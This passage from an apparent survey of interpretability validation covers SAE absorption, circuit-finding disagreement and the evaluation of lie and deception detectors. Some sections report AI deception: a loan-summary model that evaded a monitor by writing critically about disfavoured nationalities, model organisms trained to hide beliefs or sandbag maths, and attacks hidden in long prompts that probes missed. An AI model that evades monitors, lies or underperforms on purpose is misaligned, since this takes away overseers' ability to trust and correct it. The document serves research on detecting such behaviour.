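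The cause is what Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption, in which a latent for a specific feature absorbs a more general one. An SAE could represent "short" with two active latents, one for words starting with S and one for the word itself. But training rewards the SAE for using fewer latents. If the direction for "short" also contains some of the "starts with S" direction, the SAE can reconstruct the activation equally well with the S latent at zero.

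To check that the model was using the absorbed information, the researchers ablated the "short" latent. This affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other latent did. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent before ablating it.

They also produced absorption in a simple artificial example with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature appeared only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the more specific feature was present.

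Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, even though their measure counted only clear cases. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Latents in sparser SAEs tended to have few false positives but many misses, and those in denser SAEs the reverse, much as moving the PSA cutoff trades one error for the other. No SAE did as well as an ordinary linear probe.

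Absorption lowers a latent's sensitivity. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), a latent fires on seven of ten relevant tokens and other latents absorb the remaining three, so its sensitivity is 70%. Repeating the measurement would not change this, because the latent would miss the same three tokens every time. Lan and colleagues therefore recommend checking for missed cases and using interventions to test whether absorption caused them.

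Except for clear-cut properties such as spelling, researchers rarely know every case in which a latent should fire. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, so researchers can calculate each latent's precision and sensitivity. Laboratories calibrate assays similarly, using samples of known concentration.

### How accurate are the labels?

A latent may also fire consistently while its label is wrong, as when an automatic description linked the latent for Italian places to researchers' names. Paulo and Belrose had a language model label every latent in two SAEs with 32,768 latents each. The model then used each label to predict whether each of 200 passages activated the latent, as half of them did. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.5, so a typical label is informative but often wrong about individual passages. A quarter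 of the labels scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8.

Latents that recurred in more SAEs had better labels on average, but some latents with good labels did not recur. For example, one latent was labeled as responding to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and the label scored 0.87. The latent's closest match in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words.

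Latents from different runs get similar labels when the latents themselves are similar. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of paired latents' labels from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 8.3 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for the least similar pairs.

A high label score can also hide absorption. If researchers draw the inactive passages at random, few will contain the words a latent misses. The label "words starting with S" could then score well even though the latent never fires on "short".

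### One behaviour, 15,840 analyses

Researchers judge a circuit largely by its faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces a behaviour after they ablate everything outside it. The score depends on whether they replace the other components' values with zeros, averages or values from another prompt, because each option gives the circuit different inputs. In 2024 Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices of this kind. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing only the ablation method can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

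Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how much such choices change the final explanation. The study used GPT-2 small and a standard task, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale varied the method of finding the circuit, the ablation method, the way of altering the prompts for comparison, the evaluation metric, the score a circuit had to reach, the prompt template and the random seed. Every option came from published software, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment.

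The plan had 18,480 combinations of settings, but one circuit-finding method crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit reached the required score. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short claim about where the behaviour takes place (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves (sparse, moderate or distributed).

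The flip rate is the probability that two different combinations, chosen at random, lead to different claims. If N combinations produce a claim and n of them produce claim c, the flip rate is

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

where the sum runs over all the claims. F is 0 if every combination gives the same claim. With the nine claims that occurred, it could be at most about 89%. The result was 73.2%. The most common claim, with 41.1% of the total, placed the behaviour in early layers and called it distributed. The next, with 28.5%, placed it in late layers and called it sparse.

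Mahale also proposes a rule for deciding whether a company could submit such a claim to a regulator. The company lists all the settings that a competent analyst could defend, runs them and finds the share that give the most common claim. It can file the claim if

share of the most common claim ≥ 1 − α

where α is the tolerated level of disagreement. Even at the loosest tolerance in the study, 20%, the share would have to be 80%, and it was 41.1%. A regulator using this rule does not have to decide which settings are correct. But the result depends on who draws up the list, and a claim could pass because every method makes the same mistake.

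To see which choices mattered most, Mahale compared only combinations that had one thing in common:

| Held fixed | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Prompt template | 72.3% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |

The seed only determined which prompts the analysis used and made almost no difference. Seth and colleagues also report very stable circuits from several common methods when they resample the data. Circuit-finding therefore seems fairly repeatable for one analyst with fixed settings, but two analysts with different settings may well disagree.

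Circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement. It depends on how many connections a circuit needs to reach the required score, so analysts do not set it directly. In Mahale's study, it ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections.

Circuit size also affects the study's median overlap of 4%. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. A circuit of 10 connections entirely inside one of 10,000 has an overlap of only 0.1%. Based on the published counts, about 47% of pairs differed too much in size to overlap by more than 4%. The low median is therefore weak evidence that the methods found unrelated mechanisms.

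A better test is whether the circuits behave alike. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The circuits were therefore not interchangeable versions of one mechanism. However, the smallest were right only about 51% of the time, little better than guessing between the two names, so a careful analyst might have rejected them. Leaving out the 2,492 circuits with 10 connections would raise the share of the most common claim to about 61%, still well short of 80%.

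The circuit-finding methods still did better than chance. Among circuits of the same size, 27.5% of pairs disagreed, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. The mix of settings was also uneven, because one of the four evaluation metrics supplied 52% of the claims. The study covers only one small model and one task. As of August 2026, Mahale had registered a repeat on Pythia-160M but had not run it.

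### Two explanations of one network

Analysts can disagree even about a tiny network that performs a fully understood task. Several teams have studied networks with a single hidden layer that learn to combine permutations (reorderings) of five items. Given two permutations, the network has to identify the result of applying one after the other. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

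Two peer-reviewed papers reached different conclusions from the same experiment. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) concluded that the network represents each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) recreated the experiment and found that individual neurons respond to sets of reorderings, called cosets, such as all those that put item 5 in first place. The network can identify the answer by combining enough facts of this kind. Stander and colleagues supported this account with interventions as well as an analysis of the weights.

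Each earlier team had described part of the mechanism, but both had missed structure that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Each matrix reorders a small set of vectors that the network has learned. For five items, there can be five such vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions. Multiplying by a matrix then reorders these five vectors, which connects the matrix explanation to the one based on sets.

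Wu and colleagues also tested the explanations without relying on their own judgment. They wrote a program that uses an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. If the explanation is wrong, the minimum is still valid but too low to be useful. Checking all 14,400 inputs would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so a good explanation also has to make the proof faster.

The paper's unified explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained for the study, and the proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input. Neither earlier explanation alone yielded a useful guarantee, although a better translation of those explanations into a program might have done so. For the other 55% of networks, the guarantee fell below 95%, so the unified explanation may also be incomplete.

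## What takes the place of the biopsy?

Two analysts can agree about a network and both be wrong. Medical researchers check whether a test is right by comparing its results with those of a reference standard, an independent method that settles whether the condition is present. Researchers could calculate the sensitivity and specificity given earlier for PSA only because biopsies showed which men had cancer.

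### Errors in the reference

Mistakes in the reference can make a good test look poor. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of tests for lie detectors, includes multiple-choice questions on dangerous science. If Llama-3.3-70B answers a question correctly under neutral phrasings but wrongly when told that the answer would help someone cause harm, the dataset labels the wrong answer a lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) checked the answer key using another model, which disagreed with the key for 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest.

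Suppose, as a worst case, that every disputed label is wrong. Then 340 of 1,000 answers labelled as lies are honest, and 130 of 1,000 labelled as honest are lies. A detector with a true sensitivity and specificity of 90% will flag 594 of the 660 real lies and 34 of the 340 honest answers in the group labelled as lies, so its measured sensitivity is 62.8%. The table compares it with two other detectors.

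| Detector | True sensitivity | True specificity | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 100% | 100% | 66% | 87% |
| Makes errors unrelated to those in the labels | 90% | 90% | 63% | 80% |
| Reproduces every error in the labels | 84% | 72% | 100% | 100% |

The worst detector gets a perfect score. Collecting more answers of the same kind would make these misleading figures more precise without correcting them. A probe trained on faulty labels will tend towards the results in the bottom row, because training rewards it for matching the labels.

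### Human labels for truth

For simple factual statements, people can supply the reference. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on about 6,000 statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and the probes did well on topics left out of training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the work on LLaMA 30b, an open model from Meta. Their probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts after training on other topics. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to between 53% and 60%.

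Levinstein and Herrmann argue that adding negated sentences would not be enough to fix the problem. A probe learns to predict the label, and researchers can label only statements whose truth or falsity is clear to them. Almost all the true ones are also commonly believed and easy to verify online, so a probe for "true and commonly believed" would pass the same tests as a probe for truth. To distinguish the two, researchers would need statements that are true but not widely accepted, which are hard to label reliably.

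Another method avoids labels altogether. Burns and colleagues proposed it in 2022, using pairs made up of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻. They trained a probe p, whose output lies between 0 and 1, to minimise

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises outputs that do not add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes satisfied both terms easily but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. At two of the three layers tested, they had learned which sentence contained the negation. Disguising the grammar better might prevent that. But a probe that tracked "most people believe this" would also satisfy the formula wherever most people hold a view, so logical consistency cannot single out truth.

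Even accurate probe readings might not be the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew can forecast well by reversing the tips, but the uncle neither believes those forecasts nor acts on them. Similarly, a probe may extract information that the model never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann still consider it an open empirical question whether language models have beliefs.

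### Observed behaviour

Cooney and colleagues define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false, so not every false statement is a lie. A speaker can also deceive without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could do this reliably. A probe for false statements could miss such cases even if its truth labels were perfect.

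Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs is deceiving strategically, because the bluff depends on a view of what the opponent will think. A stick insect that misleads predators without intending to is not, and neither is an opossum that plays dead by instinct. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers do not yet have examples they can confidently label.

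It is often unclear which of these a model most resembles. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't penalise. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or just acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. A detector that flags these summaries has found biased writing, but that is weak evidence that it would catch a model that plans to conceal its reasons.

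Some models write out their reasoning before answering, and an explicit plan to deceive is good evidence for labeling the answer deceptive. But if researchers use only this evidence, they will label deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write out its plan, and a detector that merely responds to talk of deceiving would score perfectly. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models but doubt they will be enough for later ones, which may be able to deceive without writing the plan down.

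### Lying on instruction

The easiest way to get a model to lie is to ask it to, or to give it a role that calls for lying. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its posture and facial expression, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like MASK's, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A detector that flags the false assurance may be responding to fiction rather than lying.

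Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think its belief about its identity may really have changed, in which case "I am Qwen" is not a lie. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped its MASK roles when told it could stop role-playing.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, deal with role-play by changing the definition. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as its ordinary assistant self when it has no incentive to lie, whatever role it is now playing. Their reason is practical, since a falsehood can harm a user even if the model is only acting. The definition gives a reference that researchers can check, by putting the same question to the ordinary assistant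 several times. It is less helpful if the ordinary assistant is itself hiding something, because the reference answer would then be the lie.

The researchers had three models answer questions both as the ordinary assistant and in 15 roles, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. At first, every false answer followed a role prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a detector could have scored perfectly by recognising the prompt. They then placed both the true and false answers after the same role prompt. On Llama-3.3-70B, one earlier probe's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and another's fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

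Many earlier probes had apparently learned to detect when the model disobeyed instructions. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the earlier probes had an AUC below 0.5 on such questions, so they tended to rate the wrong answers as more truthful. One of them had an AUC of 0.105 even though it had trained on both plain and negated facts, the obvious remedy for the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found.

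Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples that included instructions to answer incorrectly, so that obeying those instructions meant giving a false answer. The probe had an AUC of 0.976 on the role-play answers with matched prompts and 1.0 on the formatting test. This shows that researchers can remove a confounder once they have identified it. But on Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe passed all three tests for confounders almost perfectly and still had an AUC of only 0.17 on the matched role-play answers, so other confounders probably remain.

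### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can also train a model to have a hidden trait and then test whether a detector finds it. These models are called model organisms, after the laboratory animals that biologists study in place of people. The researchers know the right answer only if the training produced the trait they intended. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

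Asking the models whether they have a hidden trait is not a reliable way to find out. Many of them are versions of Llama-3.3-70B, which falsely claimed to have four hidden traits in 31 of 160 answers before anyone had trained it to have them. Two newer Qwen models did so in one and four answers, respectively.

Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 model organisms from those two Qwen models. For each secret, they wrote a prompt describing it, collected the model's responses, lightly edited them and trained the model on them without the prompt. One organism was trained to treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", the feminine form.

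The researchers kept only lies in which the model's written reasoning revealed the belief. They also tested two kinds of organism on unfamiliar tasks. The gender organisms acted on their belief in 60% of cases with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. Organisms trained to do badly at maths in English reasoned about doing badly on 94% of new maths questions.

Three detectors that had worked on prompted lies did much worse on these models. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 0.5.

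| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on statements made under honest or deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe applied as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier based on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

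Judging by the AUCs, the threshold seems to be part of the problem. The first probe still tends to rank lies above honest answers, but its preset threshold hardly separates them. That probe had also failed when an ordinary Qwen model was only prompted to keep the gender secret, so training was not the only cause. The "did you lie?" probe scored well on the prompted version (0.85), so its decline probably comes from the training.

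A language model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible there. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular, because researchers must already be able to detect a lie in some way to prove that a model secretly believes something else. The test set therefore leaves out lies that nobody can detect. A detector that succeeds on these models can find secrets taught through examples of prompted behaviour, but lies that arise in ordinary training may look different inside the network. Nobody trained these models to evade the detectors, either.

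Cooney and colleagues also partly answer Smith and colleagues. A detector used as one of several tools in an audit only has to help find harmful behaviour, which researchers can confirm without knowing what the model believes. Researchers do need to know what it believes to make claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal of escaping", and Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support those claims.

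### Networks with a known circuit

For circuits, researchers can build a network whose circuit they already know. Tracr, a tool released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in language models. But most of these weights are zero, unlike those of a trained network. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides more realistic versions, made by training new networks to follow the same programs.

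InterpBench matches each step of a program to a component of a new network. During training, it swaps in a matched component's activations from another input and rewards the network if its answer changes as the program's would. It also swaps the activations of unmatched components and penalises any change in the answer. Without this penalty, components outside the intended circuit affected the output. The collection has 86 networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John".

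Gupta and colleagues tried five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), a method that learns which components it can switch off. The two had seemed about equally good when researchers compared them using circuits found by hand, so testing on networks with known circuits revealed a difference that the earlier comparison had not shown.

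The ranking may not hold for ordinary networks. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes inside the network. The gradients in these networks were unusually small, possibly because of how Gupta and colleagues trained them. But another gradient-based method did about as well as ACDC. The reference is also imperfect, since setting components outside the circuit to zero sometimes changed the output.

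Each network is tiny and runs a single algorithm. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these networks will not work on large language models. That is plausible unless the failure comes from the odd gradients. But success on these networks is only weak evidence that a method will work on a model that does thousands of things with shared components.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, combine both kinds of test. Their benchmark covers four tasks and five models, one of which has a known circuit. For that model they can measure how well a method ranks the true connections above the rest. For the other four they use faithfulness instead:

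f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m measures how strongly the network favours the right answer over the answer to an altered prompt. C is the circuit alone, N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the whole network has an f of 1. A method's score combines f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so it does not depend on one choice of size.

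The benchmark lets researchers compare methods, and teams have since competed on it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. But Lan and colleagues point out that several different circuits may reproduce a behaviour equally well, so an ordinary network may have no single true circuit to find.

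### Conditions without a biopsy

Psychiatrists have long faced a similar problem. They diagnose depression from interviews and observed behaviour, using an agreed list of symptoms. In field trials of the American diagnostic manual DSM-5, pairs of clinicians who separately interviewed the same patients agreed on major depression with a kappa of only 0.28. Even a perfect brain marker for depression would look mediocre when measured against such diagnoses, as the perfect detector does in the first table.

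Lee, Ji and colleagues (2025) write in *A Framework for Advancing Mechanistic Neurobehavioral Biomarkers in Psychiatry* that psychiatry has yet to map disordered behaviour to the underlying disorder in the brain. They doubt that better statistics will be enough, and want researchers to commit to falsifiable claims about the type of mechanism, its severity and how it changes over time. Other researchers avoid relying on the diagnosis by looking for markers that predict an observable outcome, such as whether a patient will respond to a drug. Cooney and colleagues make much the same case for using lie detectors to find harmful behaviour.

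Psychologists developed another approach for traits such as intelligence. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed judging a test by whether its results fit a network of predictions about the trait. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added in 1959 that two different methods of measuring one trait should agree more closely than one method applied to two different traits. By that standard, a deception probe should agree more closely with other evidence of deception than with a probe for disobedience, and the formatting test suggests many would fail.

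Interpretability researchers have a large advantage over psychiatrists because they can rerun the same model with a single fact changed and check whether its behaviour changes as it would if the model held the supposed belief. Smith and colleagues caution that inferring a belief from behaviour usually requires some idea of what the agent wants. Biologists can assume that an animal wants food and safety, but nobody knows what to assume about a language model. A chatbot acts only by making statements, so researchers have little else to compare those statements with. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying models that write software or use other tools, whose actions can contradict what they say.

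## What counts as an independent cohort for a neural network?

A reference standard shows whether a marker is right about a particular case. A case can be one prompt or one network, depending on the claim. Testing one man's blood a thousand times gives a precise estimate of his PSA but doesn't show how PSA varies between men. Similarly, a million prompts to one network provide only one case when the claim is about language models in general.

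Suppose researchers test a method on M networks, using n prompts for each. Its true accuracy varies between networks with standard deviation τ, and its results vary between prompts with standard deviation σ. The standard error of the average accuracy is

√(τ²/M + σ²/(Mn))

Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. Cooney and colleagues built the same type of lie-detecting probe for 31 open-weight models and tested each on about 5,000 responses. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 between models. The choice of responses adds an error of about 0.005. One model's result therefore estimates that model's accuracy precisely, but as an estimate for models in general it has a standard error of about 0.07, which more responses would barely reduce. Averaging over 31 independent models would reduce it to about 0.013, but more than half of the models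 tested belong to the Qwen and Gemma families, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Counting measurements as cases can also distort a single result. A deception probe from 2025 reportedly caught 96% of deceptive responses in one dataset while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold using individual tokens, although the probe was meant to classify whole responses. When they set the threshold using whole responses, it caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

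### Levels of independence

New test cases can differ from the original ones in several ways, which support different claims.

| New test cases | Claim that a good result supports | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the same source | The finding is more than a chance fit to the training prompts | Quirks of the source, such as its punctuation |
| Prompts from another source | The finding holds for this network on more varied text | A confounder that both sources share |
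| A network retrained from another random seed | This training recipe tends to produce the finding | Something specific to the training data or design |
| A later checkpoint (saved version) of the network | The finding survives further training | The two versions' shared history |
| A larger or smaller model in the same family | The finding holds at several sizes | Data and design choices common to the family |
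| A model from another family | The finding may hold for language models more widely | Overlap in training text, or a lucky choice of families |

A study can do well on one row and badly on another. For example, if researchers test many model families on prompts from a single source, a quirk of that source could mislead them in every family.

Retraining an SAE with a new seed only repeats the measurement on the same network, so it is not in the table. Retraining the network is a much stronger test. In the permutation work described earlier, the unified explanation gave a strong guarantee for fewer than half of the networks, so an analyst who had studied just one of them could have overgeneralized.

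A probe built for one model family usually cannot work on another, because the activations differ in number and meaning. Researchers build a new probe for each network, so a test across families tests the method for building probes.

A claim about a single deployed model may not need testing on other models. If a company wants to know whether its probe catches hacking requests sent to its own chatbot, the prompts correspond to the patients in a biomarker study. The company needs to test the probe on prompts like those its users will send, and should repeat the test when it updates the model.

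### Prompts from another source

To measure how much the source of the prompts matters, Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 105,000 examples from 18 datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.997 on held-out prompts from the same sources and 0.912 on whole datasets left out of training one at a time. Across four models, the AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower on new datasets than in ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the sources.

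Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could often get the right answer by recognising the dataset. A classifier trained to identify the dataset from SAE latents was right 96.6% of the time. Single-class datasets don't explain the whole gap, though, because accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. The overall AUC is a little harder to interpret because it ranks scores from separately trained probes together, and their scales may differ.

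Training on a single source gives worse results. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-70B to separate one set of forbidden questions from ordinary instructions. It classified 99.4% of held-out examples correctly, but caught only 0.4% of the requests in AdvBench, a different dataset containing only harmful requests. The pattern was similar in seven models from three families, so repeating the near-perfect result in another family would have been falsely reassuring. These figures depend on the probe's threshold, and the probe may have scored harmful requests higher than harmless ones while still missing nearly all of them.

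David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, recovered some of the lost performance by adding an instruction to classify the input and reading the activations after it. On datasets left out of training, this raised the average AUC by 3.8 points on a Llama model, 3.2 on a Gemma model and 0.6 on a Qwen model whose AUC was already near the maximum. Asking for a label of "A" or "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign", so the format of the task seems to have helped more than any description of harm.

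### Do SAE latents travel better?

If a latent represents a concept, a probe built from a few latents might generalise better than one built from all the activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested this on 113 labelled datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. To mimic what a researcher could know in practice, the study used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, then measured that method's AUC on the test set.

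Adding SAE probes to the available methods did not improve average performance, whether there were 2 training examples or 1,024, and whether or not the classes were balanced. SAE probes also did no better than ordinary logistic regression when up to half the training labels were wrong. With plentiful, balanced data, they beat the other methods on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when SAE probes could use every token in a passage instead of just the last, but fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could too.

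Eight datasets tested a change in the inputs, such as translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary probes again did better on average. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the text was translated into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. It was therefore a poor marker for the concept of a living room.

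Another latent separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, although it fired mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, the ChatGPT passages more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Held-out passages from the same dataset would have the same quirk. Ordinary probes also did better in Fomin's results on malicious prompts, with an AUC of 0.912 on new datasets compared with 0.838 for probes using SAE latents.

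### New kinds of lie

The change is larger for lie detectors, because the new dataset may contain a different kind of lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on simple facts that Gemma-2-9B stated under honest or deceptive instructions, then tested them on ten richer datasets. The standard probe's average AUC was 0.689. Probes trained on part of the target dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the models' activations contained information that separated the two classes, though that information may have been a superficial feature such as a full stop.

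The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The best single wording, chosen on a small validation sample, raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues made that choice using the test results, so 0.797 is an upper limit. They recommend matching the probe to the kind of deception an organisation is worried about. Cooney and colleagues later used the same varied instructions to train a general-purpose probe and found no overall gain. Its median balanced accuracy across their 31 models was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original probe.

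More data from one source does not solve the problem either. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes. The one with by far the largest training set, 129,776 responses, had an AUC of 0.901 on the role-play answers with matched prompts but 0.032 on the test in which correct answers broke a formatting rule.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that uses no examples from the test datasets. A model played deceptive and honest characters, and the difference between its average activations for the two groups was taken as a direction. In three of four models, this direction at the middle layer detected lies in other datasets better than probes trained on a single dataset. It failed on the fourth, a Qwen model, even after changes that kept the model in character much more often.

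In one dataset, nearly all the lies were false claims not to know the answer to a dangerous question. A standard probe had an AUC of 0.12 on this dataset, while checking only whether the reply denied knowledge gave 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues then compared lies and honest answers with identical wording. On the Llama and Qwen models, their main role-play directions did no better than random ones. The recipe had therefore passed a test on a new dataset partly by responding to the words "I do not know".

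### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind wanted probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in one deployed system. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the training prompts were short, but users can send close to a million tokens of code with an attack hidden inside. The table shows the error rates on prompts unlike the training prompts.

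| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.05% | 11.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 10.1% |
| Redesigned probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 14.1% |

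The linear probe averages its reading over every token, so a short attack barely changes the result when it is surrounded by a million tokens of harmless code. The attention probe gives some tokens more weight but has much the same problem. The redesigned probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so a short attack can still produce a high score.

The researchers also trained an attention probe on long prompts directly. It missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. No design did best on every test, and the redesigned probe still missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Google has used these findings to deploy probes for Gemini. The evidence fits that use because the tests deliberately varied the prompts. A replication on Llama would have provided no evidence about long prompts to Gemini.

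### Do circuits recur?

Claims about circuits often extend beyond the network studied, because researchers usually study a small network hoping to learn how larger ones work. Even within one network, a circuit found on one wording of a task may not hold for another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits found on variants of the same task. The average overlap between their most important connections ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and how the variants differed.

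In one task, Qwen2.5-7B had to keep track of which property belonged to which thing. On variant A of the task, the circuit found on A had a faithfulness of 93%, but the circuit found on variant B reached only 39%. On variant B, B's own circuit reached 108% and A's circuit reached 96%. The overlap between the two circuits was 0.46 in both cases, so overlap alone does not show whether a circuit will work on another variant.

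Low overlap may not mean the mechanism has changed, either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits from Pythia models under five input conditions. The connections common to all five had a "retention" of 71% in the 70-million-parameter model but only 14% in the 1.4-billion-parameter one. Yet in models with at least 160 million parameters, the connections found under three or more conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between those common connections and the full circuit. Larger models probably have several routes for the same computation, and the search finds different ones each time. Mahale's circuits, described earlier, were much less interchangeable, but Mahale varied the analysis methods as well as the prompts.

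Comparing different networks requires a way to decide which parts correspond. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) matched parts whose activations were correlated. The overlap between circuits in Llama-7B and Llama-70B was 0.82 for modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), 0.74 for factual questions and 0.67 for a commonsense language task. Between GPT-2 and Llama, the overlap on the same tasks was 0.68, 0.49 and 0.38. Circuits seem more similar within a model family. But matching by correlation could also produce some overlap between unrelated circuits, so these figures are hard to judge without a random baseline.

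Two networks may also agree on one aspect of a circuit and differ on another. *What, Where, and How* (2026) studied two code models and two programming languages. The same concepts had circuits in both models, but the models processed them at different depths and built up the circuits differently from layer to layer. Two models are too few to determine whether the data, the design or the random starting point caused these differences.

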